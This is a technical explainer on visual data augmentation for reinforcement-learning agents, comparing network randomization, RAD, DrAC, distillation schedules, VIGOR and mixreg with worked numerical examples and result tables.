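In the larger experiment, agents trained on 500 levels and were tested on levels that differed in both layout and appearance. Lee and colleagues withheld about half of CoinRun's fixed set of themes from training. The agents saw 17 backgrounds, ground made of dirt, grass or planet surface, and characters in beige or blue. The test used 1,000 other levels with 17 new backgrounds, ground made of sand, snow or stone, characters in green, pink or yellow, and new moving obstacles.

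Agents trained with network randomization collected the coin in 58.7% of these levels, compared with 39.8% for agents trained with cutout. In the original CoinRun study, agents trained on 500 levels scored 80.3 on unseen levels, but the test didn't use a separate set of themes. The set-ups aren't identical, but the difference in scores suggests new themes make the task much harder.

The improvement is large, but most of the generalization gap remains. The agent succeeds 99.6% of the time on its training levels, about 41 points more often than on unseen ones. The random layer can't supply new layouts, and it recolours whole images, whereas a new theme also changes shapes and patterns.

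### A maze and a robot arm

DeepMind Lab is a set of three-dimensional, first-person game environments. In this task, the agent has 90 seconds to find an object in a small maze. Each time it finds the object, it earns ten points and the object moves to a random place. Lee and colleagues trained agents in one maze with one style of walls and floors, then tested them in the same maze with 36 combinations of new walls and floors. They repeated this for ten maze layouts.

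Agents trained with network randomization scored 358.2 on average in the new styles, or about 36 finds, while plain PPO scored 55.4, or between five and six. Their scores in the training style were close, at 368.0 and 352.5, so agents with the random layer kept 97% of their training score and plain PPO agents kept 16%. Here a change in appearance alone explains nearly all of plain PPO's failure, and the random layer removes nearly all of that failure. Agents with the random layer also beat PPO agents trained on 16 rendered combinations of walls and floors.

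The paper gives 55.4 as the score of PPO with cutout in the introduction, but as the score of plain PPO in a later table. The repeated number is probably a slip, since the two methods score differently on the robot task (31.3 with cutout and 59.2 without). The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion, because either baseline is far below 358.2.

In the robot task, the agent earns reward for using a simulated Sawyer arm to lift a block from a random position on a table. It receives an 84 by 84 pixel image and the positions and speeds of the arm's joints, and its network includes a memory component. It trained with one style of table and block and was then tested in five unseen environments with different tables, floors and blocks. Network randomization scored 356.8 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 15.4, which is six times the score of plain PPO. The method therefore also works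 when the actions are continuous movements instead of button presses.

Lee and colleagues also tried attacks that change each pixel slightly, in the direction that most reduces the probability of the agent's preferred action. On the single CoinRun level, the attack lowered plain PPO from 100% to 61.5% and network randomization from 100% to 88.0%. Network randomization had a much smaller advantage with 500 levels, where it lost 15.3% of its score and plain PPO lost 19.5%, and in DeepMind Lab, where both lost about half. Training on large random changes in colour evidently gives little protection against small changes chosen by an attacker.

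### Where the layer goes and how often it is skipped

Lee and colleagues tested the random layer at different places in the agent's network in the larger CoinRun experiment, without using feature matching. The deeper the layer, the worse the agent did on unseen levels. Random layers in the network's residual connections, which are shortcuts that carry a signal past a group of layers, gave better results than plain PPO but not better than a random layer at the input.

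Their explanation is that randomizing only local features, such as colour and fine texture, is enough to help. At the input, a random convolution mixes the three colour channels and leaves the outlines of objects in place. Deeper in the network, each channel represents something the agent has learned to detect, such as an edge or part of an enemy. Mixing those channels at random obscures which features were detected, so the following layers lose information that the task requires.

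They also varied the share of clean frames in the larger CoinRun experiment. A share of 1 is plain PPO, since the random layer then never alters a frame. A share of 0.1 gave the best result on unseen levels, and the main experiments use it. They chose this setting by its score on the same unseen themes used for testing. That can inflate the score slightly, but it is unlikely to account for a lead of 19 points.

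### Evidence that the features became invariant

Lee and colleagues claim that the agent's features become invariant, meaning they stay the same when only the appearance of a scene changes. They support this with cycle-consistency, a measure that Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues devised in *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube* (2018) to check whether a network had learned to match up different people's recordings of the same Atari game.

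The measure uses two recordings, for example one on the desert background and one in space. For frame 40 of the desert recording, a search finds the space frame with the most similar features, then finds the desert frame whose features are most similar to those of that space frame. If the search ends at frame 39, 40 or 41, frame 40 is cycle-consistent. The score is the percentage of frames that are cycle-consistent. A stricter three-way version adds a third recording and counts a frame only if the search returns to it whichever of the other two recordings it visits first.

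People played the levels for these recordings, so the score doesn't depend on how well each agent plays. The features come from the penultimate layer.

| Agent | Two-way (%) | Three-way (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 18.9 | 4.4 |
| PPO with colour jitter | 32.2 | 15.6 |
| Random layer | 64.7 | 39.3 |
| Random layer and feature matching | 67.8 | 43.3 |

For 100-frame recordings, picking frames at random would give a two-way score of about 3%. On the Atari videos used by Aytar and colleagues, comparing raw pixels gave 30.5% and 8.4%, and their best trained network gave 44.2% and 27.5%. The games and videos differ, so this comparison is only a rough guide, but 67.8% is clearly a high score. Most of the gain appears without the feature matching loss, so it is not mainly a result of that loss acting on the same layer that the test examines.

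A high cycle-consistency score doesn't prove invariance. Suppose the features of frame t are (t, 0) on the desert background and (t, 100) on the space background. The closest match to each desert frame is the space frame with the same t, so every frame passes. Yet the features of matching frames are 100 units apart, and the policy could act differently on each background. Cycle-consistency shows only that the features keep the moments of a level in the same order and arrangement.

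This measure is also a poor guide to the size of an improvement in game score. Raileanu and colleagues tested it on Procgen, using frames with the same layout and different backgrounds. Plain PPO reached 20.5% on the two-way version. Their best method, which automatically selects an augmentation for each game, reached only 27.7%, but its return on unseen levels was 40% higher. They also measured how much the policy's action probabilities change when the background does. On their scale, where 0 means no change, their method reduced the figure from 0.25 to 0.16. This second test is closer to what invariance means for an agent, because it measures changes in the agent's decisions.

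The other evidence comes from activation maps, which highlight influential parts of a frame, much like the saliency maps in the *Sonic* experiments. Lee and colleagues scaled each map so that its values σ sum to 1, computed its entropy, −Σ σ log σ, and averaged the entropy over time. A map concentrated on a few places has lower entropy than one that is spread out.

The entropy of plain PPO's map was 2.77 on the training background and 3.54 on new ones, while with network randomization it was 2.28 and 2.44. If the logarithms are natural, plain PPO's map was as spread out as about 16 equally bright cells on the training background and 34 on new ones, compared with about 10 and 11 with network randomization. The random layer thus kept the maps nearly as concentrated on new backgrounds as on the training one.

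Entropy measures how concentrated a map is, but not whether it concentrates on the right objects. A map with one bright spot on a cloud has the same entropy as a map with one bright spot on the coin. Lee and colleagues also show example frames in which their agent's maps stay on obstacles and coins, but a few frames aren't enough to establish a general pattern.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) also give a general reason to be careful with saliency maps. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, they collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used the maps, and found that only three had further experimental support. They then tested a popular claim about Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. Maps often highlight a gap in the wall of bricks, which suggests that the agent aims for gaps. When the researchers mirrored the wall, moving the gap to the other side,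 the highlighting did not follow it. They recommend using the maps to form hypotheses and testing those by changing the game. The background tests in CoinRun change the game in this way, so the rise from 34.6% to 78.1% is stronger evidence than the maps are that the agent depends less on scenery.

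## How the perturbed image enters the training objective

The same random convolution can help a lot or hardly at all, depending on where the altered frame enters the training loss. Ko and Ok (2022), in *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on Jumper, a Procgen platform game, with a single background, then tested them on the same levels with new backgrounds. Plain PPO scored 3.38, and three methods that use random convolution scored between 3.77 and 8.14.

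| Method | Agent acts on | PPO's loss uses | Agent must respond alike in its | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD | clean frames | altered copies | – | 3.77 |
| Network randomization | altered frames | the same altered frames | internal features | 4.12 |
| DrAC | clean frames | clean frames | action probabilities and value | 8.14 |

*Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (Laskin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) presents RAD as an add-on that leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. RAD trains on altered copies of recorded frames. Data-regularized actor-critic (DrAC), by Raileanu and colleagues, uses the altered copies only in a consistency loss between each clean frame and its copy.

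### A ratio that doesn't start at 1

PPO's probability ratio should equal 1 before the first update. Raileanu and colleagues object that RAD breaks this rule. If f(s) is the altered copy of frame s, the ratio becomes

r = π_new(a | f(s)) / π_old(a | s).

The two probabilities now refer to different images, so they can differ even when the two policies are identical. Suppose an agent usually jumps on a clean frame but usually runs on the altered copy:

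| Recorded action | Probability on clean frame | Probability on altered frame | Ratio before any update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Run | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 |

With the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, PPO treats both ratios as large changes in the policy, although the policy hasn't been updated yet. If running has an advantage of −1, PPO compares −4 with the clipped −1.2 and uses the smaller number, −4, so this frame affects the update four times as much as it should. If running has an advantage of +1, PPO uses the clipped 1.2. Raising the probability of running further then brings no gain, so PPO stops reinforcing a good action. The ratio also has no upper limit. An action with a probability of 0.01 on the clean frame and 0.8 on the altered one has a ratio of 80.

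The objection is a little narrower than it sounds. Without clipping, the average of r times the advantage, taken over the recorded actions, is

Σ π_new(a | f(s)) · A(s, a).

This is the expected advantage of choosing an action from the altered frame, which is reasonable to maximize if the agent has to cope with altered frames, but it isn't the clean-frame objective that PPO is supposed to estimate. The clipping is a bigger problem, because it should limit how far the policy moves, but here it also depends on how differently the agent treats the clean and altered frames. The damage should therefore be small for mild alterations and large for strong ones.

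An implementation of RAD could also use the altered frame in both the numerator and the denominator, π_new(a | f(s)) / π_old(a | f(s)), and this ratio starts at 1. Raileanu and colleagues reject this version too, because the denominator has to be the probability with which the agent chose the action, and the agent chose its actions from clean frames. In the example, about 80% of the recorded actions are jumps, but the denominator for a jump is 0.2.

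Strongly altered frames can make Q-learning unstable, even though it has no probability ratio. The method SVEA stabilizes training by combining clean and altered frames.

### Why network randomization escapes the objection

Network randomization also uses the altered frame in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio. The argument against this depends on the premise that an agent can interact with the game only through true observations, because the game defines no rewards or transitions for altered ones.

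That premise doesn't hold for network randomization. The game receives only button presses, so the image the agent sees doesn't affect how the game runs. Lee and colleagues put the random layer in front of the agent while it plays, so the layer and the agent's network together form one policy for the ordinary game. In the example, the recorded actions come from this policy, which jumps with a probability of 0.2, so 0.2 is the correct denominator. The estimated advantages also describe play through the layer.

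The layer's weights must stay fixed from when the frames are recorded until the last update on them, as in Lee and colleagues' method. Redrawing the weights in between would bring the mismatch back.

Network randomization keeps the ratio sound by having the agent play from the altered images, which can make the game harder to learn. The sound ratio also helped little on Jumper, where network randomization's score of 4.12 is within the noise of RAD's 3.77 (the standard deviations are 0.51 and 0.44). Most of DrAC's lead must therefore come from something else.

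### DrAC's two penalties

DrAC leaves PPO's objective on clean frames and subtracts two penalties:

G_π = KL[ π(a | s) ‖ π(a | f(s)) ],

G_V = (V(s) − V(f(s)))²,

J_DrAC = J_PPO − 0.1 · (G_π + G_V).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ π(a|s) · log(π(a|s) / π(a|f(s))), is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. For the jumping agent, the divergence is 0.8 · log(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.8), or about 0.83. If the agent also predicts a value of 6 for the clean frame and 5 for the altered copy, G_V is 1 and the total penalty is about 0.18.

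Gradients flow only through the outputs for the altered frame, so the clean-frame outputs act as fixed targets. The consistency loss therefore gives DrAC a target probability for every action on every altered frame. This is a much richer signal than RAD or network randomization gets from PPO. PPO's signal covers only the action the agent took and relies on a noisy estimate of that action's advantage. The richer signal is probably a large part of why DrAC does better.

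Network randomization also has a consistency loss, but that loss compares internal features and has a weight of only 0.002. Two frames can have similar features and still lead to different actions if the last layer is sensitive to the small remaining difference. DrAC instead compares the outputs that determine behaviour. Removing either of its two penalties lowered the average score on unseen Procgen levels.

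To test the ratio objection, Raileanu and colleagues ran RAD and DrAC with greyscale and with random convolution on the games Chaser, Miner and StarPilot. On unseen levels, RAD scored well below plain PPO, while DrAC matched or beat PPO. The difference was much smaller when they picked the best alteration for each game, which is random cropping for half of the games, with RAD averaging 131% of plain PPO's score and DrAC 138%. This fits the expectation that RAD does worst when the alterations are strong.

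### Seven games with one training background

Ko and Ok provide the cleanest comparison because their test changes only the background. They trained on 200 levels for 25 million steps, with five runs per method. The oracle in the last column is an agent trained directly on the test backgrounds.

| Game | PPO | RAD | Network randomization | DrAC | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climber | 1.97 | 2.34 | 2.00 | 7.13 | 9.78 |
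| CoinRun | 5.48 | 5.48 | 5.65 | 7.54 | 7.11 |
| FruitBot | 10.83 | 11.61 | 15.19 | 19.77 | 29.74 |
| Heist | 5.18 | 4.78 | 5.03 | 5.47 | 7.21 |
| Jumper | 3.38 | 3.77 | 4.12 | 8.14 | 8.72 |
| Maze | 6.48 | 6.29 | 6.60 | 6.40 | 8.56 |
| Ninja | 3.83 | 3.98 | 3.36 | 6.80 | 7.81 |

DrAC is far ahead in five games and makes almost no difference in Heist and Maze. As a multiple of plain PPO's score, the averages are 1.04 for RAD, 1.08 for network randomization, 1.86 for DrAC and 2.33 for the oracle. The paper's summary also lists 1.08 for RAD, but the scores for the individual games give 1.04. The oracle's score isn't an upper limit, because learning with many backgrounds at once is harder. On CoinRun, the oracle scored 7.11, while plain PPO scored 9.64 on its single training background.

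RAD's agents learned these games well. Their average training score was 98% of plain PPO's, compared with 88% for DrAC, and on Jumper all four methods scored between 8.86 and 9.04 in training. So RAD's weakness here is that its agents didn't learn to ignore the background. This differs from Chaser, Miner and StarPilot, where RAD did worse than plain PPO. The choice of games may explain some of this. Ko and Ok left games such as Chaser out of the random-convolution comparison because object colours carry meaning there.

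The low scores for network randomization are surprising, since it more than doubled plain PPO's success rate on new backgrounds in Lee and colleagues' single-level CoinRun experiment. But that experiment ran four times as long. Network randomization draws new weights only once per iteration, so Ko and Ok's agents trained with about 1,500 draws, compared with 12,200 in the longer experiment. DrAC's algorithm makes a new draw for every frame. Ko and Ok also don't mention averaging over ten layers at test time when they describe the baseline. Their scores may therefore understate what network randomization can do with more training.

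Results on Jumper with other alterations show that the consistency loss doesn't always help:

| Alteration | RAD | DrAC |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 2.70 | 4.07 |
| Random coloured boxes | 5.48 | 4.99 |
| Colour jitter | 5.67 | 5.65 |
| Random convolution | 3.77 | 8.14 |

RAD and DrAC perform equally well with colour jitter. Random convolution is the second-worst choice for RAD but by far the best for DrAC. A likely reason is that it changes the image so much that PPO alone can't make good use of the altered frames, but an agent that learns to treat the altered and original frames alike has learned to ignore a wide range of changes in appearance.

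DrAC's lead over RAD also shrinks when the training levels already have varied backgrounds. In the three games that Ko and Ok tested this way, DrAC's average score on unseen backgrounds was 1.06 times plain PPO's, and RAD's was 0.95 times. Most of the difference came from Jumper, where DrAC scored 7.97 and RAD scored 6.74.

### Teaching the invariance during training or afterwards

A consistency loss can interfere with learning the game. DrAC's training score on Heist was 5.95, compared with 9.00 for plain PPO. Ko and Ok therefore asked whether an agent could first learn the game from clean frames and then learn to ignore appearance.

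DrAC's penalties don't work well on their own after training, because a network can reduce both to zero by giving every frame the same response. Ko and Ok prevent this with distillation, which trains one network to copy another. They save a copy of the agent as a teacher and train the agent to reproduce the teacher's clean-frame response on both versions of each frame:

L = KL[ π_teacher(a | s) ‖ π(a | s) ] + KL[ π_teacher(a | s) ‖ π(a | f(s)) ].

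The first term preserves the agent's behavior on clean frames, and the second extends that behavior to altered frames. The value has two matching terms.

InDA runs a round of distillation after every five rounds of PPO. ExDA instead trains with plain PPO for 20 million steps, records half a million frames, and then distils over those frames 30 times. ExDA omits the value terms because a finished agent no longer needs value predictions.

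With random convolution and one training background, ExDA, which distills afterwards, worked better on average than InDA. ExDA reached 2.11 times plain PPO's score on unseen backgrounds and kept 98% of its training score, while InDA reached 1.92 times and kept 88%. Most of the difference comes from a few games. On Heist, ExDA scored 8.72 in training and 8.15 on unseen backgrounds, while InDA scored 5.15 and 4.96. On Jumper, InDA's 8.16 and ExDA's 7.87 are too close to show which is better. ExDA took 7 hours on one graphics card, and InDA took 18.

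In a further test on Heist, plain PPO trained on 15 backgrounds scored 6.53 on them. An agent that trained on one background and then went through distillation with random convolution scored 8.15 on the same 15. It seems easier to learn this game on one background and generalize afterwards than to do both at once.

Other alterations work better when used from the start of training. Random cropping helps agents learn some games, and across six games InDA reached 1.80 times plain PPO's score on unseen levels, compared with 1.09 for ExDA. Random convolution had a similar effect where the training backgrounds varied. On Ninja, InDA raised the training score from 7.49 to 8.88, and across the three games with varied backgrounds it scored 1.08 on unseen backgrounds, compared with 1.00 for ExDA. It therefore makes sense to use an alteration from the start if it speeds up learning and to postpone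 it if it slows learning down.

Augmentation loses its effect if it stops early. When Ko and Ok used random cropping on Chaser for only the first 5 million steps, the agent's responses to clean and altered frames later drifted apart again. Image classifiers can keep the benefit of early augmentation, but an agent's policy and the frames it encounters keep changing during training.

No schedule can make a useless alteration helpful, but distillation limits the harm. As a stress test, Ko and Ok used an alteration that turns every frame black. On Chaser, DrAC then scored 1.49, compared with 5.63 for plain PPO, while ExDA still scored 5.10. DrAC also did badly on Chaser when it trained with two reasonable alterations at once, random colour changes and random crops, with a training score of 0.16.

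### Consistency between predicted futures

*VIGOR* extends the idea to agents that plan. Its agent has a world model, a network that turns each frame into an internal representation and predicts how that representation will change after each action. To choose an action, the agent predicts several steps ahead. An unfamiliar background distorts the representation of the current frame, and the error carries over into every later prediction.

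During training, all frames get a weak alteration, a random shift of up to four pixels. Half of them also get a strong one, which blends the frame with an unrelated photograph. Two losses then enforce consistency. The main one is

L = ‖ d(z_t, a_t) − z′_{t+1} ‖²,

where z_t is the representation of the current frame, with or without the strong alteration, and d predicts the next representation. The target z′_{t+1} comes from the real next frame with only the weak alteration. The model then continues from its own prediction and has to match the following frames too. It therefore learns to predict the same future from a strongly altered frame as from an almost clean one. The other loss keeps the representations of the two versions of a frame close together.

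Across six DeepMind Control tasks and seven kinds of visual distraction, the agent's average return was 778, compared with 599 for the planning method it builds on and 752 for the best competing method.

The researchers also tested simpler versions of the method on two DeepMind Control tasks and two tasks from Robosuite, a simulator for robot arms. The table shows each version's return under distractions as a percentage of the full method's.

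| Version | DeepMind Control | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|
| Weak alteration only | 83 | 47 |
| Strong alteration only, on every frame | 48 | 62 |
| Both alterations on every frame | 62 | 79 |
| Full mix of frames, without the two losses | 76 | 33 |

The 48% figure shows that heavily altering every frame can severely harm training, but it is rough because it comes from two tasks and the returns vary widely. Their standard deviation (412) is larger than their mean (399), so the agent did well in some cases and failed in others. On Robosuite the order is reversed, with strong alteration alone beating weak alteration alone.

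The last row is the best evidence in *VIGOR* for the value of consistency. Adding strong alterations to half the frames improved results only when combined with the two losses. Without the losses, it gave worse results than weak alterations alone on both sets of tasks.

*VIGOR* goes further and credits consistency rather than the choice of alteration, because the agent also generalized well on three DeepMind Control tasks when random convolution or the frequency filter replaced photographs. The detailed comparison in its appendix doesn't support this stronger claim. With random convolution, the agent performed well when the colours of the light, the background or the body changed, but its return dropped sharply when a video played in the background. Blending with photographs worked better overall, and the paper lists the choice of strong alteration among the decisions that matter for generalization.

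The consistency loss makes strong alterations usable, but the agent learns to ignore only changes that resemble those alterations. The Jumper results also support this, because DrAC's scores ranged from 4.07 to 8.14 depending on the alteration, even though the consistency loss stayed the same.

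## Mixing observations and their training targets

Random convolution changes one frame at a time and keeps the frame's training targets, because the right action stays the same. Mixreg blends two frames, usually from different levels, and blends their training targets in the same proportions. Wang and colleagues adapted mixreg from mixup, a method for training image classifiers.

### Mixup in image classification

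Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, trained classifiers on weighted averages of two examples. Each label is a list of numbers, with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. For images x_i and x_j with labels y_i and y_j, the mixed example is

x̃ = λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j,

ỹ = λy_i + (1 − λ)y_j.

The mixing coefficient λ comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution and lies between 0 and 1. A small α puts most draws near 0 or 1, while α = 1 makes every value equally likely. If λ is 0.7, mixing a cat photo with a dog photo gives an image that is 70% cat and 30% dog, and the network should assign a probability of 0.7 to "cat" and 0.3 to "dog".

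Ordinary training fits a network only at the training examples, so a large network can memorize them and behave erratically everywhere else. Mixup makes memorizing harder by also training the network on points between examples, where its output should change linearly from one example to the other. In one test on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues replaced half of the training labels with random ones, which a network can learn only by memorizing them. The final test error was 44.6% with ordinary training and 12.7% with very strong mixing (α = 32).

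They also compared mixup with simpler versions on CIFAR-10 with correct labels:

| Training method | Test error (%) |
|---|---|
| No mixing | 5.53 |
| Mix images, keep the label of the heavier one | 5.17 |
| Mix images and labels, similar images only | 4.98 |
| Mix images and labels, random pairs | 4.24 |

Mixing only the images helps very little. It reaches 5.17%, practically the same as the 5.18% from plain training with a stronger penalty on large network weights. Most of the benefit comes from mixing the labels as well, and random pairs work better than similar ones.

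Zhang and colleagues suggested that the same principle might help in reinforcement learning. An earlier robotics project used mixup to learn a reward function, whereas Wang and colleagues used it to improve generalization.

### What mixreg averages

The agent plays from ordinary frames, and the mixing happens later, when PPO updates the network. For each recorded step i, mixreg draws a value of λ and picks a random partner j from the same batch. Let p be the probability that the old policy gave to the action it took, V_old the old value prediction, V_targ the value target and A the advantage. Mixreg computes five averages:

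s̃ = λs_i + (1 − λ)s_j,

p̃ = λp_i + (1 − λ)p_j,

Ṽ_old = λV_old,i + (1 − λ)V_old,j,

Ṽ_targ = λV_targ,i + (1 − λ)V_targ,j,

Ã = λA_i + (1 − λ)A_j.

The action needs a different rule, because a game has no button halfway between jumping and running. Mixreg takes the action from the heavier frame, so ã is a_i if λ is at least 0.5 and a_j otherwise. PPO then maximizes its usual objective with the mixed quantities:

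min( r̃ · Ã, clip(r̃, 0.8, 1.2) · Ã ), where r̃ = π_new(ã | s̃) / p̃.

The value prediction for the mixed frame should match Ṽ_targ. PPO also limits how far this prediction can usefully move from its old value in one round of updates, so mixreg needs Ṽ_old. The exploration bonus depends on how random the current policy is on the mixed frame.

Mixreg adds very little computation. It replaces each recorded frame with a mixed one, so the network processes the same number of frames as in plain PPO, whereas a consistency loss requires an extra pass for the altered copy.

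### One pair with numbers

Suppose the agent jumped in frame i, which went better than expected, and ran in frame j, which went worse than expected. The table shows the mixed step for two values of λ.

| Quantity | Step i | Step j | Mixed, λ = 0.9 | Mixed, λ = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of one pixel | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Action | jump | run | jump | jump |
| Old action probability | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.665 |
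| Old value | 6 | 3 | 5.7 | 4.65 |
| Value target | 7 | 1 | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| Advantage | +1 | −2 | +0.7 | −0.35 |

Suppose λ = 0.9, and the current network gives jumping a probability of 0.70 on the mixed frame and predicts a value of 5.8. The ratio is 0.70 / 0.77 ≈ 0.91, so the step adds 0.91 × 0.7 ≈ 0.64 to PPO's objective. The value loss is half the squared error, ½ × (6.4 − 5.8)² = 0.18.

At λ = 0.55, the mixed action is still jumping, but its advantage is now negative, so training discourages jumping on the mixed frame. This is odd because jumping was a good choice in frame i and the agent didn't try it in frame j. The negative advantage comes from running in frame j. For this pair, this happens whenever λ is between 0.5 and 0.67, which is about 5% of draws with the setting Wang and colleagues use.

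*Generalization of Reinforcement Learning with Policy-Aware Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2021) instead takes action a_i with probability λ and a_j otherwise. With λ = 0.55, the mixed action would be a_j (running) in 45% of cases. This removes the sudden switch at λ = 0.5, but the chosen action still receives an advantage that partly belongs to the other.

Mixreg also has a mild form of the flaw that Raileanu and colleagues found in RAD, because PPO's ratio doesn't start at exactly 1. Suppose the old policy gave jumping a probability of 0.3 in frame j, and its probabilities change linearly between the two frames. At λ = 0.9, the probability of jumping on the mixed frame is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. The denominator is 0.77, because it uses the probability of running in frame j instead of jumping. The ratio is therefore 0.97 before any update. At λ = 0.55 it is 0.86, which is inside the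 clipping range. A real network isn't exactly linear and could start further from 1, but the error should be small when one frame makes up most of the mix.

### The Q-learning version

For Q-learning, mixreg minimizes

(R̃ + γ max Q̃(a′) − Q(s̃, ã))²,

where R̃ is the average of the two rewards. Q̃(a′) is the average of the Q values that the separate target network gives to action a′ on the two next frames:

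Q̃(a′) = λQ(s′_i, a′) + (1 − λ)Q(s′_j, a′).

The maximum is taken over these averages, so the target assumes the same next action in both levels. Suppose jumping and running have Q values of 5 and 4 on next frame i, and 1 and 3 on next frame j. At λ = 0.9, the averages are 4.6 for jumping and 3.9 for running. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a discount of 0.99, the target is 0.1 + 0.99 × 4.6 ≈ 4.65. Computing the two targets separately and then averaging them would give 4.85. The mixed target is never higher than that average, and it is lower whenever the highest-valued action differs between the two frames.

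Wang and colleagues apply this to Rainbow, which predicts a distribution of returns and sums the rewards from three steps before using the target network's prediction. Their version takes the next action and the discount, which is zero once an episode has ended, from the step with the larger mixing weight. Mixreg then averages the two distributions predicted for that action.

### How strong the mixing is

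Wang and colleagues set α to 0.2, within the range of 0.1 to 0.4 that worked for mixup on ImageNet. The density of Beta(0.2, 0.2) is proportional to λ^−0.8 · (1 − λ)^−0.8, which rises steeply near 0 and 1. The probability that λ is below 0.1 is 0.337, and by symmetry it is the same for λ above 0.9. So in 67% of mixed frames, one real frame has at least 90% of the weight.

| | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
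| Average weight of the heavier frame | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Heavier frame has at least 99% of the weight | 42% | 2% |
| Heavier frame has at least 90% of the weight | 67% | 20% |
| Both frames have at least 25% of the weight | 17% | 50% |

When one of the two mixed frames has a weight of 1%, it changes each pixel by less than 3 on the usual 0–255 scale. So about two fifths of the training frames look almost unchanged, and only about one in six clearly shows two overlaid frames.

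The two frames that mixreg combines nearly always come from different levels, although the method doesn't check for this. Each process in the PPO experiments runs 128 copies of the game on 500 training levels. If the levels come up about equally often, roughly 99% of random pairs come from different levels.

### Why mixing could help, and why it might not

The argument for mixreg is that mixed frames fill the space between training levels, averaged targets suit those frames, and a network that responds linearly between levels does better on new levels.

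Wang and colleagues contrast mixreg with cropping, coloured boxes and random convolution, which they describe as local changes to a single frame. A mixed frame can be far from both of its sources, so mixing should add more variety. The choice of α limits this effect, since most mixed frames stay close to a real one. Mixed frames also don't look like new levels, because they show two sets of faint platforms in old places instead of solid platforms in new ones. Mixing therefore gives the agent no direct practice on new layouts, and any benefit there must come from changing how the network responds to frames in general.

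A more basic objection to averaging the targets is that a mixed frame has no true value for the averaged target to match. The average of two game screens, with two overlapping levels and two half-transparent characters, isn't a state the game can reach, so nobody can play on from it to measure its value.

Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, give a reason why this might not matter. Valid images occupy only a small part of the space of all possible images, which they call the data manifold. Outside it there is no correct label, so a straight-line target contradicts no label and only narrows the range of functions the network can learn. The target is wrong when a mixed image happens to look like a real image with a different label, which Guo and colleagues call manifold intrusion. For example, a handwritten 1 mixed with a 5 can look like an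 8, but its target is half 1 and half 5. *GenLabel* (2022) measured the harm by removing such mixes from the training data. Accuracy rose by more than 1% on 24 of 38 datasets and changed by less than that on the other 14.

Collisions of this kind are probably less harmful in games. Objects in a game are normally solid, so the network can easily distinguish a blend of two frames from a real screen. Most mixed frames that look real have nearly all the weight on one frame, so their targets are nearly right. The averaged value target differs from the heavier frame's target by the lighter weight times the difference between the two frames' targets. In the worked example, with targets of 7 and 1, a lighter weight of 1% makes a difference of 0.06.

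Mixreg also doesn't require data on what would happen after a mixed frame. PPO's value targets come from real play, and the Q-learning version evaluates the real next frames and then averages the results. A wrong prediction on a mixed frame therefore doesn't feed directly into later targets.

A mixed target can train the network toward a wrong answer even when it doesn't contradict any other target. If the true relation is y = x², then x = −1 and x = 1 both give y = 1, so their midpoint, x = 0, gets a target of 1 instead of 0. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives small examples like this, in which the model that best fits the mixed data differs from the one that best fits the original data. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) also constructs a dataset on which mixup fails to minimize the error on the original examples,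 but proves that mixup does minimize it under fairly mild conditions.

Some methods for control tasks mix recorded steps but try to stay closer to real data. *Continuous Transition* (2020) applies mixup to these tasks and describes the original mixup's samples as lying outside the data manifold. *Neighborhood Mixup Experience Replay* (2022) mixes only steps that are close to each other, to keep the results near real ones. Mixing neighbors makes sense when the observation is a list of positions and speeds, because a position halfway between two nearby positions is usually possible. With game screens, however, the nearest frames mostly come from the same level, so the method would lose the mixing between levels that mixreg is meant to provide.

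### Does a more linear network generalize better?

*On Mixup Regularization* (Carratino, Cissé et al., 2020) explains mathematically why mixing makes a network smoother. It proves that mixup is equivalent to moving every example and its target part of the way towards the training set average, then adding random noise to both. The two kinds of noise are linked, so when the input moves towards another example, the target moves towards that example's target. Training on such noise penalizes steep changes in the network's output.

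With α = 0.2, the first operation moves each observation and training target 10% of the way to the average. If the average value target is 5, a target of 10 becomes 9.5. Carratino and colleagues found that classifiers are more accurate when test images are shifted the same way. For an agent, this would mean moving each test frame 10% of the way to the average training frame, which mixreg doesn't do.

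A smoother network doesn't necessarily perform better. In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the benefit of smoothness without mixed targets. They trained agents with PPO on ordinary frames and targets. They also passed four blends of each of several pairs of frames through the policy network and fitted a polynomial to the change in action probabilities across the blends. A penalty on the polynomial's coefficients, weighted more heavily for higher powers, discouraged the policy from changing erratically between frames.

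The experiments used 500 training levels on the hard setting, with three runs per game. The penalty raised the final score on unseen levels of Dodgeball, FruitBot and StarPilot, and agents learned faster in Jumper. These results are the best support for the idea that smoother behaviour between frames helps on new levels. They support smoothness in general more than linearity, because the penalty also discourages straight-line changes, though less strongly than curved ones.

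The same researchers left the value network out of the penalty because the value of a frame can change suddenly, for example when the character steps over the edge of a cliff, and a smooth network would predict such jumps badly. This is also an argument against averaging value targets, as mixreg does. They also found that mixing labels didn't help consistently with text. On a test of whether sentences are grammatical, mixup lowered a language model's score from 62.3 to 61.0, while the score with their penalty was 62.5. They suspect that requiring targets to change linearly between examples is too strict for language.

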